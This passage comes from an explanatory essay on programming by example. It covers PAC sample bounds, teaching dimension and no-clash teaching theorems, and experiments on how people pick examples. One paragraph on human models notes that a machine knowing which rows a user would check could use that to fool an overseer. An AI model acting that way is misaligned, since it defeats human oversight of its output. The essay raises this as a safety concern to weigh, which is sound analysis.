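Gold's theorems promise success after some finite time, which might be after a billion rows. A later approach, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s, asks how many random examples make a good result likely. Suppose the hypothesis space $H$ is finite and contains the target program. The user will accept a program that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and wants the chance of ending up with a worse one to be at most $\delta$. It is enough to have $m$ random examples, where

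$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The derivation starts with one program that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. It agrees with a random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so it agrees with $m$ independent examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are fewer than $|H|$ such programs, so the chance that any of them agrees with all $m$ examples is less than $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$ to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

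For a million programs, 5% error and 95% confidence, $\ln|H|$ is about 13.8 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0. Their sum, multiplied by 20, is about 336.2, so the user needs 337 examples for this guarantee. A spreadsheet user is more likely to type one to three. With three examples, the formula gives an error bound of about 560%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%.

Even with a small hypothesis space, a user may need many random examples to identify the right program. Suppose only two programs remain, and they differ on the 5% of names whose first letter someone typed in lowercase. One prints "E" for "eli Vance" and the other prints "e". Three random rows will include no such name about 86% of the time ($0.95^3$), leaving both programs consistent with the examples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such name, the user needs 59 random rows, even though the hypothesis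 space has been cut from a million programs to two.

A prior can reduce the number of random examples needed. Chan and Cotterell give a version of the bound, which they trace to Blumer and colleagues (1987), with $\ln(1/p^0(f))$ in place of $\ln|H|$, where $p^0(f)$ is the prior probability of the program the synthesizer returns. The bound is still 337 random examples if a million programs are equally probable, but it falls to 106 if the returned program had a prior probability of one in ten. This guarantee holds even if the prior poorly predicts what users want.

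To work from only three examples, a synthesizer has to rely much more heavily on its prior. Suppose 95% of the users who type "G" and "A" for the first two names would want "E" for "eli Vance". A synthesizer that always chooses the upper-case program will satisfy that 95% without a third example.

Users can also need fewer examples if they choose them well. A user who scrolls down to "eli Vance" and types "E" rules out the lower-case program with one example, while it might have taken dozens of random rows to do so. The PAC bound assumes that the examples are a random sample of the inputs that matter, so it doesn't cover this user or one who fills in the top three rows. If the column is sorted so that names without a capital come last, those three rows may be less informative than a random sample.

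### Counting programs is not enough

The PAC bound depends on how many programs the hypothesis space contains, not on which ones. For a million programs, the bound is 337 examples, whether an engineer chose them after watching people use spreadsheets or a computer chose them at random. But the random million would almost certainly leave out the program the user wants, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

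Gold's theorems have the same limitation. They show that someone must restrict the hypothesis space, but the restriction need not contain any information about people. Papazov and Flammarion's time limit, for instance, concerns only how long programs take to run.

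## Proofs about how few examples a helpful teacher needs

The PAC bound assumes that examples are drawn at random. Research on machine teaching instead assumes that a helpful teacher knows the target program and picks examples that will identify it. The resulting theorems establish how much a good choice can reduce the number of examples needed, and their proofs show where the reduction comes from.

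### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

Most of this theory concerns programs that answer yes or no, such as a rule that flags some rows of a spreadsheet. Theorists call such a program a concept, and the hypothesis space a concept class. An example is an input with its correct answer.

In the classical model, a teaching set for a concept is a set of examples that fits this concept and no other in the class. Any learner that discards inconsistent concepts will then find the target, whatever its inductive bias. The teaching dimension of a class $\mathcal{C}$ is the size of the smallest teaching set for the concept that is hardest to teach:

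$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \ \min\{|S| : C \text{ is the only concept in } \mathcal{C} \text{ consistent with } S\}.$$

In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) credit this definition to Shinohara and Miyano (1991) and to Goldman and Kearns (1995). They illustrate it with a class that contains every one-element set and the empty set. In a spreadsheet of 500 rows, this could be the class of rules that flag exactly one row as a duplicate, or none. If row 212 is the duplicate, the user only has to flag that row, because no other rule in the class flags it. If there is no duplicate, the user has to mark all 500 rows as fine, because after 499 the rule that flags the remaining row still fits. The teaching dimension is therefore 500, the number of examples the empty set needs.

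A user who flagged nothing would expect the machine to infer that there was nothing to flag, but a learner that only discards rules inconsistent with its examples can't infer that.

*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller class, made up of four regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of characters and not others. After a character, `{1}` means exactly one copy of it, `{2}` exactly two, `+` one or more, and `*` any number, including none. The table shows which of four strings each expression matches.

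| String | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 001 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 00 | no | no | no | yes |

`0{1}` and `0+1*` need only one example each, because only `0{1}` fails to match "001" and only `0+1*` matches "00". The other two expressions need two examples each, because no single answer in the table belongs to either one alone. "01: yes" and "0: no" together fit only `0+1{1}`, and "01: no" and "0: no" together fit only `0{2}1+`. The teaching dimension is therefore 2.

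The user has to know what else is in the class to find these teaching sets. If the builders added `0{2}`, which matches only "00", then "00: yes" would no longer be enough to identify `0+1*`. The classical model requires only that the learner be consistent with the examples, but it assumes the teacher knows the machine's hypothesis space very well.

### Collusion, and a test for it

A teacher and learner can get by with fewer examples if they cheat. Suppose they agree beforehand to number the strings and the expressions in the order of the table. To teach expression number 2, `0+1{1}`, the teacher presents string number 2 with its correct answer, "0: no". The learner ignores the answer and returns expression number 2. One example is enough to teach any expression this way, and the same scheme works for any class with at least as many inputs as concepts.

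Theorists call this collusion, or a coding trick. The examples are correct, but the learner does not treat them as evidence about the target. Papazov and Flammarion's coded first input is the same kind of trick.

*Teaching a Smarter Learner* (Goldman and Mathias, 1993; journal version 1996) proposed the model behind the usual test for collusion. The teacher's examples must be correct for the target concept. If the learner identifies the target from them, it must still give the same answer after any number of further correct examples.

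The position code fails this test. Suppose the target is `0+1{1}` and the teacher presents "0: no", as the code requires. Someone then adds another correct example, "001: yes", which is also the code's example for `0{2}1+`. The two examples now include everything the code uses to teach either expression, and both are correct for both expressions. The test therefore requires the learner to return `0+1{1}` and also to return `0{2}1+`. It can't return both, so no learner can use this code and pass.

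### No-clash teaching

Kirkpatrick and colleagues based a definition on this kind of failure. Here "teaching set" more broadly means whatever examples the teacher gives for a concept, even if other concepts also fit them. Two concepts clash if each is consistent with the other's teaching set. A plan that assigns a teaching set to every concept is non-clashing if no two concepts clash. The no-clash teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that the best non-clashing plan uses for any one concept.

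One concept may fit another's teaching set, as long as the second does not also fit the first's. For example, `0+1*` matches "01", so it fits the teaching set "01: yes" for `0+1{1}`. The two don't clash if the teaching set for `0+1*` is "00: yes", because `0+1{1}` does not match "00".

| Expression | Classical teaching set | Position code | Non-clashing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0{1}` | 001: no | 01: no | 0: yes |
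| `0+1{1}` | 01: yes; 0: no | 0: no | 01: yes |
| `0{2}1+` | 01: no; 0: no | 001: yes | 001: yes |
| `0+1*` | 00: yes | 00: yes | 00: yes |

There are six pairs of expressions to check in the last column. Only `0+1*` matches "00", so the three pairs that include it do not clash. Neither `0+1{1}` nor `0{2}1+` matches "0", so neither clashes with `0{1}`. The remaining pair, `0+1{1}` and `0{2}1+`, does not clash because `0{2}1+` does not match "01". The plan is therefore non-clashing, and since the expressions cannot be told apart without examples, the no-clash dimension is 1.

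This plan is the same as the position code, except that the strings "01" and "0" are swapped and their answers changed to match. In both, the learner relies on knowing which string goes with each expression. Three expressions fit "001: yes", but a learner with the non-clashing plan returns `0{2}1+` because the teacher would have chosen "01" or "00" for the other two. Pu and colleagues build a synthesizer that uses a probabilistic version of this reasoning.

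The reduction in examples is larger for the class of duplicate-row rules. The user flags the duplicate if there is one and otherwise gives no examples. Every rule fits the empty teaching set of the rule that flags nothing, but that rule does not fit "row 212: flag" or any other flag. No two rules clash, so one example is enough where the classical model needs 500, or $n$ for a spreadsheet of $n$ rows.

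Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that no plan that passes the Goldman–Mathias test can do better than the best non-clashing plan. Suppose first that a plan has no clashes. When the learner receives a set of examples $S$, it looks for a concept that fits all of $S$ and whose teaching set lies entirely inside $S$. There can't be two such concepts, because each would fit the other's teaching set, which is a clash. Adding more correct examples to $S$ keeps the target's teaching set inside it, so the learner's answer stays the same and the plan passes the test.

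If two concepts in a plan clash, both fit the union of their teaching sets. Given that union, the learner would have to return both concepts, as happened with the position code, so the plan fails. The plans that pass are therefore exactly the non-clashing ones.

### Why a ranking cannot always match it

A fixed ranking, such as one an engineer might build into a synthesizer, can also reduce the number of examples needed. If the learner ranks "flag nothing" above every rule that flags a row, the user with no duplicates needs no examples. Theorists call this preference-based teaching. The teacher gives enough examples to make the target the highest-ranked concept that fits them.

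For some classes, a ranking doesn't reduce the number of examples a teacher needs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe one such class, with four concepts arranged in a ring. If a shop holds its sales in two consecutive seasons, for example, there are four possible rules. The example "spring: yes" fits both spring–summer and winter–spring, and every other single example also fits two rules. Any ranking has a rule with no other rule below it. The ranking can't help with that rule, so the teacher needs a classical teaching set of two examples. With a non-clashing plan, the teacher needs only one example for each rule, the first season of the pair.

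Simon (2022) showed in *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* that the gap can grow without limit. In his tournaments, each player meets every other player once, and each player's concept is the set containing that player and everyone they beat. To teach Ann's concept, the teacher presents "Ann: yes". If Ann beat Bob, she is not in Bob's set, so his concept does not fit her teaching set. One player in every pair beat the other, so no two concepts clash, and one example is always enough. But if coin tosses decide the matches, about half the concepts fit any one example and about a quarter fit any two, so it takes many examples to rule out all the concepts but one. Simon proved that in some large tournaments with $n$ players, every concept needs at least $\log_2 n - 2\log_2\log_2(2n) - 4$ examples, rounded down, in the classical model. For a million players, this lower bound is seven.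 Ranking the concepts doesn't avoid it, because one of them must again be at the bottom.

### The VC dimension and an unfinished proof

The VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, measures how many random examples a learner needs to learn a class. A class shatters a set of inputs if its concepts can label those inputs with every possible pattern of yes and no. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. In the table of regular expressions, the strings "01" and "0" receive all four patterns. Three strings have eight possible patterns, too many for four expressions, so the VC dimension is 2.

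Theorists don't know whether the no-clash dimension can ever exceed the VC dimension. If it can't, a class that is easy to learn from random examples is also easy to teach, because the teacher never needs more examples than the VC dimension. Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of no class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension, but the proven limit is far higher. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) proves that teaching with the best ranking needs at most $39.3752d^2 - 3.6330d$ examples when the VC dimension is $d$, and no-clash teaching never needs more than that kind of teaching does. For $d = 2$ the bound is 150 examples, although nobody has found a class with that VC dimension that needs more than two under no-clash teaching.

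Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, claim to have settled the question for finite classes. They look for a set of $d$ labelled examples that fits only one concept in the class, make it that concept's teaching set, and remove the concept. They then repeat the search among the remaining concepts. If every search succeeds, no two concepts can clash, because the teaching set of whichever concept was removed first does not fit the other.

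Liu and Li argue that the search must succeed at every step, since otherwise the VC dimension would be greater than $d$. This argument is wrong. Manfred Warmuth devised a counterexample, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues print in full. It is a class of ten concepts over five inputs, with VC dimension 2. There are forty ways to choose two of the inputs and label them, and each fits two or three concepts. None fits exactly one, so the search fails before removing any concepts.

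The claim may still be true. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a non-clashing plan for Warmuth's class that uses two examples per concept, so the class is not a counterexample. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) describes the general question as open and proves the inequality for one family, in which each concept is a point and its neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples are enough for each of these concepts, whereas *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026) had needed up to five.

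### Long examples, and large numbers of programs

Even the best plan can't teach an unlimited number of concepts with a few examples each. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that with $n$ inputs and at most $d$ examples per concept, a non-clashing plan can teach at most $2^d\binom{n}{d}$ concepts. For a spreadsheet of 500 rows, the limit is 1,000 concepts with one example each and 499,000 with two. A class of a million rules therefore includes at least one that needs at least three examples. Three is far fewer than the 337 random examples that gave the PAC guarantee for a million programs, but the PAC bound applies to any class of that size, and three examples may not be enough for a particular one.

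If inputs can be of any length, the number of examples is a poor measure of the teacher's effort, because one very long string could encode a whole program. In *The Teaching Size* (2019), a study of universal languages (those that can express any program), Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri proposed measuring the total size of the examples instead. Encoding a program in an example helps the teacher much less by this measure. There are fewer than $2^{20}$ binary strings shorter than 20 bits, so no agreement between teacher and learner can give each of $2^{20}$ programs (about a million) its own teaching set of fewer than 20 bits.

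### What the saving measures

When someone picks a row at random, a yes-or-no answer about it supplies at most one bit of information on average. With a non-clashing plan, one example from a 500-row spreadsheet can identify any of up to 1,000 rules, which takes about ten bits. The answer supplies one of these bits, and the choice of row supplies the other nine. The learner can use those nine only if it knows which row the teacher would have chosen for each rule. The plan therefore needs fewer examples because the teacher and learner already share a convention for choosing them.

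The convention can be entirely arbitrary and still pass the test for collusion. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give a plan for teaching any subset of two items. Suppose a rule may or may not flag invoices and may or may not flag receipts, and the two questions have nothing to do with each other. The classical model needs an answer to each. Under the plan, the teacher gives only one:

| Rule | Example |
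|---|---|
| Flags neither | invoices: no |
| Flags invoices only | receipts: no |
| Flags receipts only | receipts: yes |
| Flags both | invoices: yes |

No two of these rules clash, so the learner correctly infers what to do with invoices from an answer about receipts. This looks very much like a code. The Goldman–Mathias test rules out codes that stop working when the learner sees more correct examples, but this one still works. Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* that the test may be too weak for some settings, and propose a stricter one.

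There is no agreed definition of collusion. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) lists several other proposals, including a requirement that a method work for any ordering of the concepts or examples. *Matching based Parameters* (2026) mentions recent papers that describe the Goldman–Mathias condition as unnatural in some applications. For programming by example, it matters more in practice whether the user and the machine share the same convention.

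In the shop example, naming the last season of the pair also gives a non-clashing plan, and it is as efficient as naming the first. But suppose the user names the first season and the machine expects the last. A user who wants spring–summer gives "spring: yes", and the machine interprets this as winter–spring. The same mismatch makes it get all four rules wrong, whereas a literal synthesizer, which only discards inconsistent programs, would keep the right rule as one of two candidates. Neither convention is mathematically better, so the user and the machine need some other basis for choosing the same one.

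### Whether a convention is a human model

An engineer could write a non-clashing plan as a lookup table for two computer programs to use. The plan would contain no information about what people want, approve of or do, so it would not be a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. The theorems apply to any teacher and learner that follow the same plan, human or not.

When the teacher is human, someone has to make the teacher's and the machine's conventions match. The user could learn the machine's convention, as programmers learn the syntax of a language. A manual might include the instruction "always name the first season", and the machine's only assumption about the user would be that they follow the manual. This might work for four rules, but for a realistic hypothesis space the user would have to memorise or calculate an enormous table. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that even deciding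 whether a class has a non-clashing plan with one example per concept is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method that works for every class. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011) also notes that a human teacher and a machine might be unable to agree on an ordering of concepts if they represent the concepts differently.

The other option is to give the machine a convention that people already follow. The machine then relies on an assumption about human behaviour, such as "users who want nothing flagged will flag nothing" or "users pick the awkward rows". Experiments have to establish how people choose examples, but a machine that uses the results has a human model in the broad sense, even if it never receives any English.

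This should worry a safety researcher more if the information would help the machine fool an overseer. A fixed rule about users who flag nothing would barely help with that. A detailed model of which rows a particular user would choose as examples could help more, because the awkward rows that someone notices while teaching are plausibly the ones they would check in the result. A literal synthesizer avoids the problem but needs more examples. In the table of regular expressions, only two of the four expressions need a second example, but the user with no duplicate rows would have to give 500 examples instead of none.

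## Experiments on how people choose examples and read each other's choices

If people already share some habits of choosing examples, a machine could rely on those habits instead of requiring users to learn a convention. Psychologists have looked for such habits by asking some volunteers to teach a simple concept through examples and others to work out a concept from examples. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) sets out and tests a mathematical model that much of this research uses.

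### A model of helpful teaching

Let $h$ be a hypothesis about the concept, such as a candidate program, and let $d$ be a set of examples. The teacher knows the true $h$ and chooses examples with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

The more a set of examples would make the learner believe $h$, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The number $\alpha$ controls the strength of this preference. If $\alpha$ is 0, the teacher picks at random among the correct sets, and if it is very large, the teacher almost always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout, so a set that makes the learner twice as confident in $h$ is twice as likely to be chosen.

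The learner has a prior $P(h)$ and reasons backwards from the teacher's choice:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Unlike a literal synthesizer, this learner also considers how likely a teacher with $h$ in mind would be to choose these examples.

Each formula depends on the other, so we solve them in rounds. We start with a teacher who picks correct examples at random and calculate what a learner would conclude from each set. Then we calculate which sets a helpful teacher would choose for that learner, and what a learner who expects this teacher would conclude. We repeat this until the probabilities stop changing. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through these rounds. People might reach the same answers with a simpler method.

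The appendix to their paper gives a small example. The learner must identify a hidden segment of one, two or three adjacent cells in a row of three. The six possible segments are equally probable, and the teacher reveals two cells, each marked "in" or "out". Suppose the segment fills the whole row. If the teacher reveals the two end cells, only the whole row fits, so the learner's belief in it is 1. If the teacher reveals the middle cell and either end, a two-cell segment also fits, so the belief is ½. The helpful teacher therefore reveals the two ends with probability 1/(1 + ½ + ½) = ½, while a random teacher does so a third of the time.

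In the next round of the same case, the learner benefits by taking the teacher's choice into account. Suppose the teacher reveals that the left cell is in and the right cell is out. The segment could be the left cell alone or the left and middle cells, and a learner who expects random examples gives each a probability of ½. But a teacher with the left cell alone in mind would choose "left in, right out" only one time in five, because "left in, middle out" and "middle out, right out" each identify that segment. A teacher with the two-cell segment in mind would choose it one time in three, because no other option is better. The learner now gives the two-cell segment a probability of ⅝, and further rounds move this towards 1. No-clash teaching relies on the same kind of inference, without the probabilities.

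### Rectangles, lines and causes

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments, beginning with the rectangle game. Of the 73 students who took part, 18 began as teachers. They saw a rectangle on a screen and clicked two points to help someone else find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the rectangle's corners, compared with 50% expected from random clicking. Of the outside points, 97% were in the band nearest the edge, compared with 33% expected from random clicking.

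These 18 students and another 26 then saw pairs of marked points, heard that a teacher had chosen them, and drew the rectangle they thought the teacher meant. When both points were inside, they tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. The remaining 29 students, who clicked two points themselves and found out whether each was inside before drawing a rectangle, showed no such tendency.

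Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, say the rectangle game showed that learners do worse with the same helpful points if they think the points are random. It didn't show this, because the comparison group worked from different points, and Shafto and colleagues measured where the points lay in the rectangles people drew, not whether the rectangles were right.

Their second experiment did keep the examples the same. In it, 28 people looked at 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 mm long, and chose three to teach someone else how the lengths varied. Nearly half chose a short line, a medium one and a long one, although a random draw would most often give three medium lines. Another 84 people each saw three cards, either chosen by a teacher or drawn at random, and rated how likely new lines were to belong with them. The experimenters separately varied whether they told people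 that a teacher had chosen the cards or that the cards were drawn at random.

People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of new lengths than people who believed the cards were random. This is reasonable, since a teacher would have included lines near the extremes. But people who saw random cards and believed a teacher had chosen them accepted the narrowest range. Random cards usually cover less of the true range, so these people probably treated fairly ordinary lines as the extremes.

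The third experiment was about cause and effect. Three variables could each be on or off, and 30 of the 86 students had to show a learner how they were connected by switching on two different variables in turn or the same one twice. The model predicted their choices well, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for the three kinds of connection. Learners then saw some ambiguous cases, including one in which somebody had switched on the same variable twice and both of the others had come on each time. The first variable might cause both of the others (a common cause), or it might cause the second, which causes the third (a chain). A teacher with the chain in mind would have switched on its middle variable the second time, so the repetition is evidence for a common cause. Learners who believed a teacher had made these choices favoured the common cause, while those who thought someone had been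 exploring had no clear preference.

The model describes teachers better than learners. When a cause occasionally failed to produce its effect, only learners who had first been teachers drew the inferences the model predicts. Similarly, in the rectangle game with one point inside and one outside, learners who had not taught tended to place the inside point away from the corners, the opposite of what the model predicts. Interpreting a teacher's choices seems to be harder than making them, and to get easier with practice.

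### Strings that almost match

Ouyang and Frank studied a task much closer to programming by example. They asked 40 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to help teach a friend four regular expressions, and kept the data from 39 of them. The expressions matched strings of three or more lowercase a's, strings of exactly five digits, strings ending in "s", and strings enclosed in square brackets. Participants wrote strings and marked each as matching or not. The instructions asked for helpful examples but did not explain what makes an example helpful.

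Participants wrote 1 to 13 strings per rule and mislabeled 6.6% of them. Many of the strings came in pairs, such as "12345: yes" and "1234: no", in which a small edit turned a match into a non-match. To measure this, Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were within about two single-character edits of each other. Each set of strings contained 3.27 groups on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Of the 130 groups, 102 began with a matching string.

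These near misses are informative because they can exclude similar rules. For the five-digit rule, "hello: no" is correct but also fits the rule "any number of digits", which "1234: no" excludes.

When Ouyang and Frank gave each set to ten other people, success varied a good deal by rule and by set. Given examples like "12345" and "aaa", some people understandably thought the five digits had to be in increasing order, and others thought any single repeated letter would do in place of the a's.

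Ouyang and Frank then gave the sets to two computer learners. The plain learner preferred short rules and penalised rules that disagreed with the labels. The other used Shafto and colleagues' reasoning to estimate how likely a teacher would be to give these examples for each rule, with an added preference for few and short examples. In the most favourable comparison, the learner that modelled the teacher reached 0.8 accuracy, compared with 0.25 for the plain learner. However, the two did equally well when $\alpha$ was set to 1. Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may be choosier than that value implies.

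The best result is less impressive than it looks, because each learner had only three rules to choose from: the target and two similar rules that Ouyang and Frank wrote. A random guess would have been right a third of the time, so the plain learner did worse than chance. Even with so few rules, there were too many possible example sets to search, so the model of the teacher covered only sets that people had written, including new ones that Ouyang and Frank collected for the extra rules.

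A more important limitation for using examples in place of words is that most participants received the rules in English, because they did not know regular expressions. The English version of the five-digit rule says that the string has exactly five characters and that they are all digits. A teacher who has read this can produce near misses by breaking one condition at a time, so some of the neat pairing may come from the wording of the rule. A user who recognises a correct output but has never put the rule into words might choose examples less systematically.

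### Clear cases instead of borderline ones

People do not always teach with borderline cases. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable. They then held up photographs one at a time and told the robot whether each object was graspable, using as few photographs as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze, but participants did not know that it learned nothing.

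According to the theory of teaching dimension, a teacher whose robot already knows the order of the objects should show it two cards, the last ungraspable object and the first graspable one. Nobody began near the boundary between ungraspable and graspable objects. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. The average sequence had about eight cards. Most people said afterwards that they wanted to begin with clear examples.

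Their sequences mostly followed one of two patterns. Fourteen people alternated between the extremes and worked inwards, and another 14 moved along the ruler from one end towards the other. The other three, all from the group that could speak freely to the robot, used only graspable objects and explained in English why each one was graspable. Khan and colleagues speculate that these people saw no need for negative examples because they had already described the rule.

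Khan and colleagues show that starting with extremes can be the best strategy when the learner doesn't know which feature matters, even though it looks inefficient. A toothbrush and a building differ in colour, price and many other ways besides graspability. Suppose the learner picks at random among the one-feature rules that fit the examples. A rule about an irrelevant feature will be right only half the time. When the two examples are further apart on the relevant feature, more rules about that feature fit them, so the learner is more likely to pick one, although its threshold may be a little off.

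To make this precise, they put graspability on a scale from 0 to 1, with the true boundary at ½. The teacher shows one graspable object at position $a$ and one ungraspable object at $1-a$. If $c$ is the total distance between the two objects on all the irrelevant features, the learner's expected error is lowest when

$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2+2c}-c+1}{2}.$$

With no irrelevant features, $c$ is 0 and $a$ is ½, so the teacher should show the boundary. With nine irrelevant features, $c$ is 3 on average and $a$ is about 0.94, close to the extreme. As teaching continues, the examples rule out the irrelevant features and the best choices move towards the boundary, as people's did when they worked inwards. The explanation fits that behaviour but came after the experiment, and Khan and colleagues had not yet tested its main prediction, that people will start at the boundary if there are no irrelevant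 features.

It would also explain why teachers in the rectangle game behaved differently. They knew the learner was looking for a rectangle, so no irrelevant features could confuse the learner. Perception may matter too, because a learner who might misjudge a borderline shape gains little from seeing one. Shafto and colleagues reanalysed a 1997 experiment in which adults taught categories of shapes that were hard to tell apart, and again the teachers preferred examples away from the boundary.

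A synthesizer can make a serious error if it is built on the wrong assumption about how users choose examples. Suppose a user wants to flag invoices over £500 and begins by flagging one for £9,000, a clear case. A synthesizer designed for borderline examples will infer that the threshold is just below £9,000.

### Teaching with a single necklace

In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) allowed teachers only one example. Each of 151 people designed necklaces of ten green and orange beads. Every necklace had to contain three motifs, patterns of two or three beads that a learner had to recover from it. There are 1,024 possible necklaces and 220 possible sets of motifs, so a necklace always leaves some doubt about which set the teacher meant. If we write the colours as 0 and 1, the necklace 0000000111 contains the motifs 000, 11 and 001, but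 it also fits 13 other sets. The necklace 0001100011 contains the same three motifs but fits 46 other sets, so it is a worse example.

People's necklaces were simpler than random necklaces with the same motifs, meaning that a shorter computer program could produce them. The model of Shafto and colleagues also favored simpler necklaces, because they tend to fit fewer sets of motifs, but people's necklaces were simpler still. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, which lists the three motifs in order from the left and then adds two spare beads. The model favored 1000000101. The version of the model that best matched people's choices combined helpful teaching with a bias toward motifs that a learner could read off from left to right.

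In a second experiment, 295 learners saw necklaces without knowing where they came from. They recovered the most motifs from necklaces people had made, fewer from the model's and the fewest from random ones. On average, they recovered only about one motif in three. A simulated learner that assumed every necklace was a random choice recovered slightly more than the human learners did (1.17 motifs versus 0.99). On 30% of trials, the human learners named motifs that the necklace did not contain, so some may not have been paying attention. Ham and colleagues therefore show that human teachers make better examples than the model does. They do not show that human learners learn everything they could from those examples.

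### When the teacher leaves something out

A learner who assumes the teacher is helpful also draws conclusions from what the teacher does not show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this with 85 preschool children and a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection. In one condition, an adult said she would show the child how the toy worked, then made it squeak. In a second, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third, she set off the squeak apparently by accident, and in a fourth, she did not make the toy squeak. She then left each child to play.

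| What the child saw | Time playing | Kinds of action | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted demonstration | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No squeak | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The children who had a full demonstration explored less and discovered less. They sensibly inferred that there was nothing more to find, because a helpful adult who knew about the light and the music would have demonstrated those too. The inference was wrong only because the experimenter deliberately withheld them.

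With 64 other children, Bonawitz and colleagues found that whom the teacher addresses also matters. Children who were shown the toy directly found an average of 0.50 other functions, compared with 0.75 for those who watched the adult teach another child and 1.31 for those who watched her teach their parent. The children may have reasoned that another child needed to know the same things as they did, whereas an adult might not. They may also have paid less attention when the adult was teaching a parent, although they learned to make the toy squeak equally well.

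A synthesizer could make the same mistake as the children. For example, a user might type initials for three ordinary names and stop because the preview looks right. If the synthesizer is built on the assumption that a helpful user would have pointed out any awkward rows, it will treat the lack of further examples as evidence that there are none. A literal synthesizer avoids this error because it infers nothing from missing examples.

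### From small concepts to real tasks

In every experiment where people chose examples, they chose them with a learner in mind and used corners or near misses without being told to. But they knew they were teaching, because the instructions asked them to help a learner, and Ham and colleagues offered a bonus for examples that worked. A spreadsheet user mainly wants the column filled and may type the first three outputs only because those rows are at the top. We cannot learn from these experiments how often such a user deliberately chooses examples.

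The teachers also had a complete and settled rule, while a user who has never thought about a name like "'t Hooft" doesn't have one.

Small concepts also make it easy for the teacher to guess what else the learner might be considering. Everyone in the rectangle game knew that the answer was a rectangle. A user of a synthesizer with millions of candidate programs doesn't know what the candidates are. They can imagine how a colleague might misread their examples, but the synthesizer may go wrong in quite different ways. Near misses that would help a colleague could therefore be of no use to a synthesizer that would not have made the same mistake.

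The basic model assumes only that teachers prefer helpful examples, without specifying what kind those are. But Ham and colleagues had to add a reading direction to match what people did, and Ouyang and Frank relied on example sets that people had written. People's choices also varied with the task, and included corners, near misses and clear cases. To interpret these choices correctly in real work, a machine will probably need a more detailed model of its users than the basic one.

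## Experiments that compare examples with words

Most of the people who wrote example strings for Ouyang and Frank had first read the rule in English. They could have given learners the English rule instead, and learners might have understood it better. Several experiments test this by giving some learners examples of a task and others a description of it.

### A game with hidden values

In *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues paired people online for a game in which one taught the other what to collect. The screen showed 20 objects, five in each corner. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and was worth plus or minus one point. The learner could see the objects but not their values, and had eight seconds to move around and collect some. The teacher could see both the objects and their values. After each round, teachers in the language group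 sent chat messages, while teachers in the demonstration group replayed the level as the learner watched. After ten rounds, learners had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

The easiest rules depended on one feature. For example, blue objects might be good and pink ones bad. The intermediate rules combined two, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest used all three. The 208 pairs who finished did better with language, especially on the harder rules. Based on the regression by Sumers and colleagues, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language for the easiest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate rules and 3.6 times for the hardest.

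Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this is weaker. If a teacher collects mostly triangles, for example, a learner may conclude that all triangles are good.

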